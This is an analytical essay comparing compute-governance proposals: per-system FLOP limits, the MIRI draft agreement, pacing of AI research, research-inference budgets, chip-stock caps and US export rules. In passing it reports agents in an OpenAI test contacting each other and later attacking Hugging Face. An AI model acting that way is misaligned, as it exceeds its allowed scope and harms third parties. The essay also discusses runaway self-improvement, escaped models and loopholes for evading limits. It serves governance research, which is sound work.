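If a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, one answer to a customer might add 10^15 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the training compute, so training makes up almost all of the total for everyday questions. An agent that works on its own for months can add far more, because each output builds on earlier ones and includes their compute. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the same model would reach 10^27 FLOP after about 104 days, unless a person significantly changed its input before then. Together, the limits of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second therefore restrict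 how long a system can run at full speed without human involvement.

The count also covers models that developers build from other models. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's training compute includes the large model's. Aguirre's count would also include heavy inference used to make training data, because the data shaped the new model. Deployment budgets would miss that inference. He notes that the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include less. By his method, a model that its developer puts at 10^26 FLOP could have a higher total.

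### Linked and independent copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each use 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as in the first section's example. If each copy serves a different customer, no copy can change another's answer, so they are 1,000 systems running at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each. If the copies divide up a programming project and read each other's code, a different result from any copy could change the finished program, so they are one system running at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Sharing the same training doesn't make the copies one system, because the training counts once toward each output's total and the totals of separate outputs aren't added together.

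The same test applies to less obvious cases. If 1,000 copies attempt one problem and a program picks the best answer, all the attempts count, because a better answer from any of them could have changed the choice. If a person picks, the attempts may not count. Aguirre excludes trial models that a developer trains and then discards based on human judgment, and the same reasoning seems to apply to discarded answers.

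The essay is inconsistent about what the rate limit applies to. The policy chapter applies it to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", which fits the causal graph. A table in the appendixes instead prohibits any model that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. If that total includes all copies of a model, the limit would work like a deployment budget for each model, and a developer could get around it by running several models.

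Aguirre suggests that the speed of the whole computing cluster is a good approximation of the inference rate for a model running steadily. This is reasonable if the cluster works on one task. But one group of chips usually serves many copies of a model, and by this measure a cluster that answers thousands of unrelated customers would seem to be one enormous system. The causal definition is more careful and treats unrelated copies as separate.

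### The limits in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, proposes lower limits. Its first aim is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, with corresponding training limits of 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP.

Miotti added the speed limits after an earlier draft treaty. That draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned the development, deployment and use of systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and regulated those above 10^21. Both thresholds counted only the compute used to develop a system, so a state could have run any number of copies of a permitted model at any speed.

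Under a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a licence. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

It is less clear what the 10^19 prohibition applies to. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison describes it only as a processing speed. It can hardly apply to a country, which would then be limited to 10,000 H100s, and 100 data centres at the licensing threshold would use up that allowance. A limit on whole facilities is also unlikely, since it would outlaw today's large data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI oppose even a ban on building new ones in the United States. The limit therefore probably applies to a cluster or a system. If it applies to a cluster, it would also slow training, because a cluster of that speed would need more than three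 years to perform 10^27 operations.

The table converts the four figures into numbers of chips and copies, assuming 20% utilisation and 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, as in the first section. It treats each figure as the peak speed of the chips behind one system.

| Limit | H100s | Linked copies | Full-time workers, at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s, Aguirre's prohibition | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
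| 10^19 FLOP/s, prohibition in *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 40,000 | 170,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, Aguirre's reporting threshold | 1,000 | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, licence threshold in *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 400 | 1,700 |

If a regulator counted the operations the chips actually performed, each limit would allow five times as many copies. A single system could then have 2 million copies under Aguirre's prohibition.

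Even the stricter prohibition, the 10^19 FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path*, leaves room for large groups of agents. The 1,200 agents that found each other in OpenAI's July test needed about 300 H100s, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at peak. That is above the licence threshold in *A Narrow Path*, but its prohibition is about 33 times higher and Aguirre's is more than 300 times higher. The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would use about three-quarters of the 10^19 limit if they all worked together.

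### Total labour under a per-system limit

The hypothetical developer in the first section has 600,000 H100-equivalents for inference and runs 2.4 million copies. Under Aguirre's limit, it could keep running all of them, even as six cooperating systems of 400,000 copies each, the largest size the rule allows. If the copies served separate customers instead, each would be far below the limit.

A lower limit wouldn't reduce the total either. With a limit of 10^17 FLOP/s per system, the same developer could run 6,000 systems of 400 copies each. This split would hardly affect a company that replaced its customer-service staff with AI, because a copy handling one complaint doesn't need information from the others.

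Aguirre's limit therefore restricts the compute of each AI system, while a deployment budget restricts the total. A budget that cut the developer to 240,000 copies would prevent most of the labour, but all 240,000 could work on one project, and they would need only 60% of the compute that Aguirre allows a single system. His limit would allow ten times as much labour, but in groups of at most 400,000 copies. A per-system limit would not address concerns about mass unemployment or the total economic weight of AI.

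The rate limit also restricts speed less than its wording suggests. Aguirre wants the caps to stop AI from "operating too quickly" and warns that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. One copy of the example's model running at 100 times its usual speed would use only 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of useful compute, so a system at the limit could run 4,000 of these copies. For a model of this size, the limit would restrict how many fast copies a system could run but wouldn't slow any of them down. A much larger model would use more compute per token and reach the limit with fewer copies.

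### The case for limiting systems

Aguirre separates the kinds of AI that governments must prevent from those they must manage. He mainly wants to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence and people can no longer control them. He wants prohibited activities defined as precisely as possible, and a limit in FLOP is much easier to apply than a judgment about what a system can do. For the general-purpose AI that people already use, where the boundaries are often unclear, he prefers liability law, licences and safety reviews.

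This accounting is well suited to catching a runaway, in which AI systems would train their successors with little human help. Each generation's count would include the compute of the one before, so unless people made significant changes along the way, the count would eventually reach 10^27 FLOP, even if every model were small. A threshold applied to each training run separately could miss this.

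The limit would also restrict AI research that a total cap might allow. Under the first section's assumptions, the million copies that do research at 50 times human speed in the *AI 2027* forecast would need a cluster with a peak of about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If they worked as one system, that would be 125 times Aguirre's limit. The company could keep only 8,000 of them in one group.

Ordinary users would notice little, because asking a chatbot a question uses a tiny fraction of the allowed compute. Aguirre expects the requirements to fall on a few large companies. Regulators would see how much the chips compute, but not the data or the models. A per-system limit also spares the low-priced services that a total cap would probably drive out of the market, and it doesn't force operators to keep idle chips that an escaped model could use.

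Leahy and Alfour similarly believe the risk of human extinction is concentrated in superintelligent systems, and they object that a ban on new data centres does not directly address that risk. If they are right, limiting the total amount of ordinary AI work would have large downsides and leave most of the extinction risk in place. This is a strong argument against a total cap as a defence against extinction, but it doesn't address worries about unemployment or a company with millions of loyal AI workers.

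### Deciding when copies are one system

The limit works only if a regulator can tell which copies are linked. OpenAI would have declared the agents in its July test as tens of thousands of small systems, but the 1,200 that made contact became one system under Aguirre's definition, which OpenAI had not intended. Their compute stayed far below his limit, but if the same thing happened in a large enough fleet, an operator could exceed the limit without knowing.

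The breadth of the definition is another problem. Many agents read web pages, some of which other agents wrote, and one company's purchasing agent may negotiate with another company's sales agent. In both cases, a change in one agent's output could change the other's, so the causal graph would join them. If regulators counted every such connection, much of the world's AI would be one system, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would become an extremely strict global cap. If they ignored weak connections, developers would have reason to make the connections between their groups look weak. Aguirre says to count a computation in doubtful cases, which favours the strict reading, but his claim that the rule would affect only a few companies requires a looser one. He also doesn't explain how two companies would share responsibility for a system that their agents formed together.

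Copies can be linked after they have done the work. Suppose ten clusters, each running at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, work separately on the same problem for 30 days, and each stays below both limits. If a program then combines their findings, the final output draws on 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of inference, performed at a joint rate of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Both limits have failed, but a regulator who inspected any one cluster during the month would have found nothing wrong.

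Aguirre suggests enforcing the speed limit with hardware that lets each chip connect only to an approved list of other chips. This would cap the size of a fast cluster, which matters for training because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. But copies of an AI system can cooperate through ordinary text messages, as OpenAI's agents did, so several small clusters could still behave as one large system.

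### Human steps in the chain

A human contribution ends the tracing only if it is a "significant change", a phrase Aguirre does not define. A manager clicking "approve" would not qualify and an expert rewriting a plan clearly would, but most supervision falls between the two. If small edits were enough, a developer could end the tracing by hiring people to make them.

A company might need only a small staff to get around a limit on each system. Suppose the company in *AI 2027* divided its million AI copies into 125 groups, each small enough to be legal, and had each group write a ten-page summary every day. Fifty employees, each rewriting 25 pages a day, could pass every group's findings to the others. If rewriting counted as a significant change, the groups would remain separate systems.

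This loophole only partly defeats Aguirre's purpose. Copies that work at 50 times human speed would do 50 days' worth of human work between daily exchanges, so waiting for people to rewrite what they exchange would slow their cooperation considerably. The people doing the rewriting might also notice that something was wrong, and a runaway AI that has to wait for them every day is easier to stop. But the rewriting does almost nothing to reduce how much work the copies do, and a hurried or badly paid editor may change the wording without understanding the content.

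### Harms that need no link

Several of the harms in the previous section don't require copies to communicate. In the hacking campaign example, ten copies attack each organisation, so each team could run on two or three H100s. An operator could run 240,000 of these teams without forming a system larger than ten copies. The persuasion campaign needs about 30,000 copies, and each could hold its conversations separately. Even if a central program adjusted the messages as results came in, the campaign would fit inside one permitted system.

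Copies can also fail together without exchanging anything, because they share the same flaws. A million customer-service agents with a common flaw still count as a million systems under the causal test. The rule counts messages between copies as a link, but their common origin doesn't affect the rate limit.

The most serious difficulty is that a limit on each system could still permit a very large group of AI copies. A system at Aguirre's limit would work as many hours as 1.7 million full-time workers, not far below the 2.1 million people at the world's largest employer. If Karnofsky is right that large numbers of human-level copies are dangerous, a group this size could be dangerous without being superintelligent.

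Aguirre accepts much of this. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He writes that unless the limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause social disruption or acute dangers. The threats he lists include the automation of most office work and the spread of vast numbers of AI agents, but he relies mainly on legal liability and safety regulation to deal with them.

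Those rules also apply to each system separately. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. A system would be exempt from this strict liability if it stayed below a compute threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s or less, at least ten times lower than the caps. With a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, an exempt system could run up to 40,000 linked copies. A company could run a hundred such systems, with 4 million copies in total, and each would be exempt.

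## Restricting training and research while leaving deployment open

Aguirre's limits restrict how large an AI system may become. Other proposals would let people run existing models on any scale and restrict only how developers build new ones. Their supporters think the gravest danger comes from models more capable than today's, so they want governments to limit training and AI research, and at most monitor inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed version. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction.

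### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft would postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model (a thousandth of Aguirre's limit) or more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. For any training above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but assigns supervision to a new international agency.

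Developers had already passed these limits when MIRI published them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 existing models above the prohibited level. They chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, which have historically cut the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year.

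All existing models could stay in use. Many have open weights, so no government could stop people from running them, and companies could keep selling services like ChatGPT. The draft defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so running a finished model doesn't count, however many copies run or however long each one reasons.

The agreement could therefore increase the number of copies at work. The developer in the first section's example uses 60% of its million H100-equivalents for inference and runs 2.4 million copies. If the agreement stopped its training runs and it moved all its chips to inference, it could run 4 million. The draft has one optional measure that could slow such growth, a limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year, which the coalition could impose to stop countries from stockpiling them.

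Inspectors would watch all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, using cameras, power readings and operators' declarations of what their chips are doing. They would look for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. The draft doesn't limit the amount of permitted inference, but two of its provisions could reduce it. The coalition could slow down chips, or the connections between them, to make permitted inference easier to tell from training. And if it couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, regardless of how much inference they were running.

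Scher and colleagues leave inference open partly because, they argue, checking that nobody is building a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. They also want to give states a reason to join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and a later post by MIRI's governance team suggests attracting other countries by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. A cap on total inference would reduce what the coalition could offer.

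### When inference would need limits

This permissive approach depends on how capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues say that inference would need controls as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. The same applies if a model could do a substantial part of AI development, because the better algorithms it found could make up for limits on hardware. They don't design these controls, but they expect them to be more invasive than the rest of the agreement.

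In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not clearly seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The second condition has since come closer to being met. In an August 2026 review of the evidence, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic leaders that point to full automation by 2028. Those leaders have a commercial interest in the claim. IFP also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in what models can do.

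The date an agreement takes effect therefore matters a great deal, because the draft would protect whatever models existed on that day. If states signed it in 2028 and the companies' forecasts had come true, it would allow unlimited use of models that can do AI research, the case in which the draft says inference needs controls. MIRI's later post adds that inference would also become more dangerous if a country outside the agreement built a better model than any available inside it.

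The draft has no limit on inference that officials could tighten in an emergency. The head of its technical body could immediately lower the training thresholds for 30 days, and could change the size at which clusters need monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. Adding a cap on inference would probably require an amendment, which both the United States and China would have to agree to.

The draft prohibits research that would significantly advance general-purpose AI, including research on better inference methods. The wording does not exempt research by AI agents, so the ban also covers the inference they run to do it. But the enforcement methods are designed for human researchers. The coalition would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about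 5,000 technical staff.

Far fewer machines could supply the same hours. At the earlier rate of 4.2 employees per copy, about 1,200 copies running on about 300 H100s would match 5,000 people. Even the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, with 16 H100s, could run about 64 copies, which would match about 270 people. These estimates assume that a copy is as good as a skilled researcher, which current models are not.

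### Pacing

Support for slowing AI research without slowing the use of AI grew in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it.

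The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories didn't specify what a slowdown would involve, so a supporter of a total cap could sign the letter as easily as an opponent.

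IFP tried to give "pacing" a definite meaning, with two steps. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that research. The company could use them for inference and new applications, which would spread existing AI more widely, or for making AI safer and society more resilient.

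IFP's pacing proposal would limit the riskiest AI research and leave more compute for the public, whereas a deployment budget limits how much AI the public can use without directly limiting research into better models. The amount of compute involved could be large, since IFP says leading companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve customers.

In the economic models of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer divides all its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so compute taken from one use goes to another. *Agreements Have a Clock* starts with 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If the developer moved half of its capability research compute to customers, their share would rise to 70%, and it could run 56% more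 copies of its AI for them.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, to write guidelines for this in advance, but it doesn't recommend that any company start now. It gives thresholds only as examples, such as a model finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. It proposes no limit on research compute, and it accepts that an industry that paced itself might still improve its models much faster than today's industry does.

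### The cost of capping everyone

The main argument for leaving deployment open is that a total cap would restrict medicine, science and ordinary users as well as harmful uses. IFP makes a similar objection to bans on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems. By that standard, a cap on inference alone is worse than a data centre ban, because it would restrict the uses IFP wants to encourage without restricting training.

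The harm a cap would do depends on where the government sets it. A cap above current use would do no harm until demand reached it, while a cap at a tenth of current use would close most services. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the benefits of better models, possibly for decades.

The cost argument is weakest when the worry is ordinary use of AI. A government that fears the rapid replacement of workers would see it happen faster under IFP's version of pacing, because the compute taken from research would supply more labour to the rest of the economy. IFP regards the faster spread of AI as a benefit. Its concern about power is that a company might keep its best models for itself, and wider access to those models would reduce that risk.

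### Research as a use of inference

The strongest objection to leaving deployment open is that AI research is itself becoming a form of deployment. A developer uses inference when its agents write training code or plan experiments. Under a rule that limited only training, a company could put a million agents to work on its next model without breaking the law until it began a prohibited training run.

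Some writers use "inference" in a narrow sense that can hide this problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines it as serving customers and separately notes that AI models can do AI research. IFP's recommendation to move compute "towards inference" also refers to use outside the company's own research. In this narrower sense, a developer could leave inference open and still limit its research agents. But a regulator who checked only whether a chip was training or running a model would count those agents as permitted inference.

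Both IFP's pacing and the research ban in the MIRI draft must therefore distinguish research from other work, as well as training from inference. Inspectors may be able to distinguish training from inference by chip activity, such as how much data the chips exchange. But an agent writing code for a training run puts much the same load on the hardware as one writing code for a shopping website, so an inspector must know what the work is for to tell them apart.

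### A budget for research inference

A budget covering only the inference a developer uses for AI research would fall between a total cap and open deployment. It would not restrict customers' use, but it would limit the number of copies working on new models. Nobody seems to have published a specific figure for such a budget. The closest proposals in purpose are IFP's pacing and the delay before internal use that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic suggested. Barnett's example of a monthly cap of 10^21 FLOP applied to research compute in general. If a developer used all of it on agents like those in the earlier example, it could run about eight copies.

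To apply the budget, a regulator would first need to list the activities that count toward it, such as writing training code, designing experiments and generating training data. The developer would run this work under separate accounts, record the compute it used and report the total. Auditors would sample the work in other accounts to check for listed activities. IFP already asks companies to publish how they divide their compute among tasks, though it wouldn't make this a legal duty.

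The table shows how large several budgets would be for the developer in the earlier example, which runs 2.4 million copies in all.

| Share of useful inference allowed for AI research | Copies | Full-time workers, at human speed | H100s at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240,000 | 1 million | 60,000 |
| 1% | 24,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 10,000 | 600 |

Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people. To limit one company to that many digital researchers, its research budget would have to be about 0.1% of its inference. If just 1% of the company's other inference were research that auditors mistook for ordinary use, the hidden research would be about ten times the budget. A larger budget would be easier to check but would restrain research less. How much less depends on how much extra researchers speed up the work,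 which is disputed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough idea of what a limit might achieve. In its model, the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so cutting that compute to a quarter halves the pace. Better AI also makes each unit of compute more productive. With the same compute, an AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field would do research ten times as fast as one that has only just automated the engineering. A regulator would have to cut research compute to a hundredth of its earlier level to keep the pace from rising. A limit set as a fixed share of the developer's compute would loosen over time, because the model assumes that total compute doubles every six months. The pace would then double every year even if the AI did not improve. These figures are assumptions chosen for the model, and they cover all research compute, not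 just the inference that AI researchers need.

AI research needs compute both for AI agents that act as researchers and for experiments, which often involve training a small model and measuring the result. A budget for research inference would limit the agents that design experiments, but the developer could spend the spare compute on larger experiments designed by people. A complete limit on research would have to cover both uses, and Barnett's caps on research compute could cover the experiments.

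### Relabelling

A developer that wanted to exceed its budget could describe the extra research as something else, perhaps most easily as safety research, since IFP's pacing would encourage companies to move compute into it. Much safety work also makes models more useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably does both, and a test that finds a model's weaknesses shows the developer what to improve. IFP considers a rule that would permit reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, only if it aims to make models better aligned with human intentions, but concedes that such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle". A budget that counted safety testing would avoid this problem, but it would give companies a reason to test their models less.

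A developer could also hide research within ordinary engineering. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that much of AI research is software engineering. An improvement to the software that serves customers can also let research agents run faster, and the developer could truthfully record the work as product maintenance. It could also sell access to a subsidiary or a friendly contractor, which would do the research and send back the results, while the developer's accounts showed a paying customer. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover anyone who does the listed work, including universities and rival firms that rent the model, and regulators would also need to look into customers' use.

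Deployment work can also become part of research after it is finished. A company might run agents for its customers all year, which is ordinary deployment, and later train a new model on the records. The regulator would then have to correct the earlier accounts or control how developers use such records in training.

A simpler rule would put all of a company's internal use of AI under the budget and exempt only what outside customers buy. Auditors would no longer have to decide whether a piece of internal work was research, safety testing or maintenance. The budget could also be much larger than 0.1% of inference, so small errors would matter less. But it would limit harmless internal uses such as accounting and customer support, and a company that stopped using agents for those could still spend the whole allowance on research. The rule would also depend on telling real customers from fake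 ones.

Relabelling on a large scale would be risky while people still run the research, because many employees would know about it, but fewer would as agents take over more of the work. Whistleblower protections would add to the risk, and IFP supports strengthening them. It also thinks a government could already enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, without new technology, though this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals. Such threats would do little if the government itself wanted the research to continue in secret.

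## Limiting national chip stocks, and what a use budget would add

A limit on how many AI chips a country may hold would cover every chip regardless of its use, so auditors would not have to distinguish research from other work. Chips are also much easier to count than computations, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and a large cluster fills a building and draws as much power as a town. On this view, governments should limit the hardware and let its owners decide what to run on it, even though a determined state might hide some of its chips.

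The United States followed similar reasoning in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on where large clusters and the weights of advanced models could be located. BIS placed no new restrictions on people in other countries who used those models over the internet.

### How a chip stock limits use

No chip can work faster than its peak speed, so a country's chip stock sets a ceiling on how much AI it can run:

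maximum use in a year = combined peak speed of the chips × seconds in a year

Suppose the million H100-equivalents in the first section's example belong to a country instead of a developer. Running at a combined 10^21 FLOP/s, they could perform at most 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. At 20% utilisation, they would do about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP of useful work, of which 3.8 × 10^27 would be inference.

A use budget has an effect only if it is lower than the amount of inference the chips would otherwise run. A budget of 10^28 FLOP a year would change nothing until utilisation rose above 32%. A budget of 5 × 10^27 would let the country keep its present deployment and move about half of its research chips to inference. Only a budget below 3.8 × 10^27 would reduce the number of copies already running.

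Countries may run much less inference than their chips allow. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated from demand in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that inference for China's AI services needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, out of a total stock of about 2.8 million. It assumed that chips assigned to inference are busy about 55% of the time. If all 2.8 million served users at that rate, China could run 6.5 times as much inference without buying more chips.

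The total of 2.8 million is partly a guess, since the author assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is at work at any moment. However, ChinaTalk reported that a colleague who counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity reached nearly the same figure in April 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even at the low end of that range, inference could grow fourfold.

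### Stock limits, use budgets and switching

If a treaty froze the example country's stock at a million H100-equivalents but set no limit on use, the country could still move all its chips to inference and run 4 million copies, as it could under the MIRI draft. Doubling utilisation to 40% would raise the number to 8 million, more than three times the number on the day the country signed.

A use budget without a stock limit has the opposite weakness, the idle chips described earlier. A budget of 240,000 copies would keep 60,000 chips busy and idle 540,000 that used to serve customers. The government could later break the agreement without buying or building anything. The most worrying use of the idle chips would be to train a new model, and the time needed is easy to calculate:

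training time = training compute ÷ (combined peak speed × utilisation)

Training usually achieves higher utilisation than inference, because engineers can schedule it in large, steady batches instead of waiting for customers. At an assumed 30% utilisation, the country's whole fleet would perform 3 × 10^20 useful operations a second. It could complete 10^27 FLOP, the most Aguirre would allow for any AI output, in about 39 days, and 10^24 FLOP, the limit on new training runs in the MIRI draft, in just under an hour. The 540,000 idle chips alone could complete the larger amount in 71 days and the smaller in less than two hours, while the other chips continued their declared tasks.

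A real switch would take longer. The calculation treats the fleet as one machine, but inference chips are often spread across many sites, and training a single model across them requires very fast connections. Engineers would also have to prepare the data and run tests, perhaps for months, though they could do much of this on a small part of the fleet. An inspector who visited once a month would probably see a 39-day run but could easily miss one that took an afternoon.

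Combining the two limits gives inspectors more time. A treaty that allowed 240,000 copies could also limit the country to 75,000 chips, leaving 15,000 spare for repairs and busy periods. If the country used every chip for training, a 10^27 FLOP training run would take about 17 months and a 10^24 FLOP run about 12 hours. A small stock therefore protects well against very large training runs, but much less against smaller ones.

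| Limit on the example country | Copies it may run | Copies its chips could run at 20% utilisation | Time for 10^27 FLOP of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of 1 million H100-equivalents | 4 million | 4 million | 39 days |
| Use budget of 240,000 copies, with 1 million chips | 240,000 | 4 million | 39 days |
| Use budget of 240,000 copies, with 75,000 chips | 240,000 | 300,000 | 17 months |

The use budget adds less with so few chips than it would alongside a large stock. It still prevents the country from raising utilisation to 40% and running 600,000 copies, which the stock limit alone would allow.

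The greater advantage of a use budget is that it can start at once. To get from a million chips to 75,000, the country would have to destroy, export or wear out 925,000 chips that probably cost their owners tens of billions of dollars. By contrast, it could cut its use on the day an agreement begins, and raise it again if the parties change their minds. States could therefore start with a use budget and let their stocks shrink towards it. Until the stocks had shrunk, the parties would have to accept the risk that a state would quickly exceed its budget by using its spare chips. Inspectors could seal those chips, which would make a violation easier to notice but wouldn't delay it much.

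### The AI Diffusion Rule

American export controls are the existing rules closest to a national chip limit. The United States imposes them unilaterally on other countries without limiting its own stock, and they can cover only chips that depend on American technology. But they show how officials have tried to count and divide compute.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840.

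The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, put countries into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington sufficient security assurances. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would approve export licences by default until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) called this a "global rationing system".

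The allocation did not cover all the chips a country could host. A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with its own allocation in each country, rising to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not count towards the host country's total. With ten such companies, a country could have hosted 3.2 million H100s on top of its own allocation of 50,000. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count either.

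Other limits applied to the companies that owned the chips. An American or allied company with a worldwide authorisation could place at most 25% of its computing power outside the favoured group of countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

BIS based the companies' allocations on the size of the clusters it expected developers to need for training, and kept those allocations about a year behind the frontier. It did not estimate how much work AI models running on the chips could do. It also did not restrict online access to models, so a country that had used up its allocation could still have bought the work of any number of model copies running elsewhere.

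The rule was never really tested. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration said that month, after protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Sales to China as a share of American sales

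A later rule ties the limit on sales to China to US sales instead of setting a fixed number. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, lets officials consider licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 instead of presuming a refusal. One condition is that the total computing power of a product sold to China and Macau may not exceed half the total sold to American customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale.

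If American customers had bought two million H200s, for instance, exporters could apply to send up to a million to China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million could run 4 million copies of the model in the example. The limit rises whenever American customers buy more, and it applies to each product separately. It doesn't count the chips that China already has or makes. A ratio like this protects an American lead while both countries' totals keep growing.

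Exporters must also give BIS a list of the chips' intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, and confirm that no military user will get access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, American policy barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent those chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to sell computing to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

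An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap by stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, or 3,000 copies of the example's model. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to all these companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. A data centre that begins such a service later must get permission even if its chips are already in place.

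This resembles a deployment budget more than any earlier export control, because the trigger depends on who uses the chips. But the threshold is based on capacity, and apparently not on how long the customer uses it. A company that rented 700 H100s all year would stay below the threshold, while one that rented 10,000 for an hour would seem to exceed it, despite using only about a six-hundredth as many chip-hours. The threshold of 12 million TPP is also not a maximum, because officials can license larger amounts case by case.

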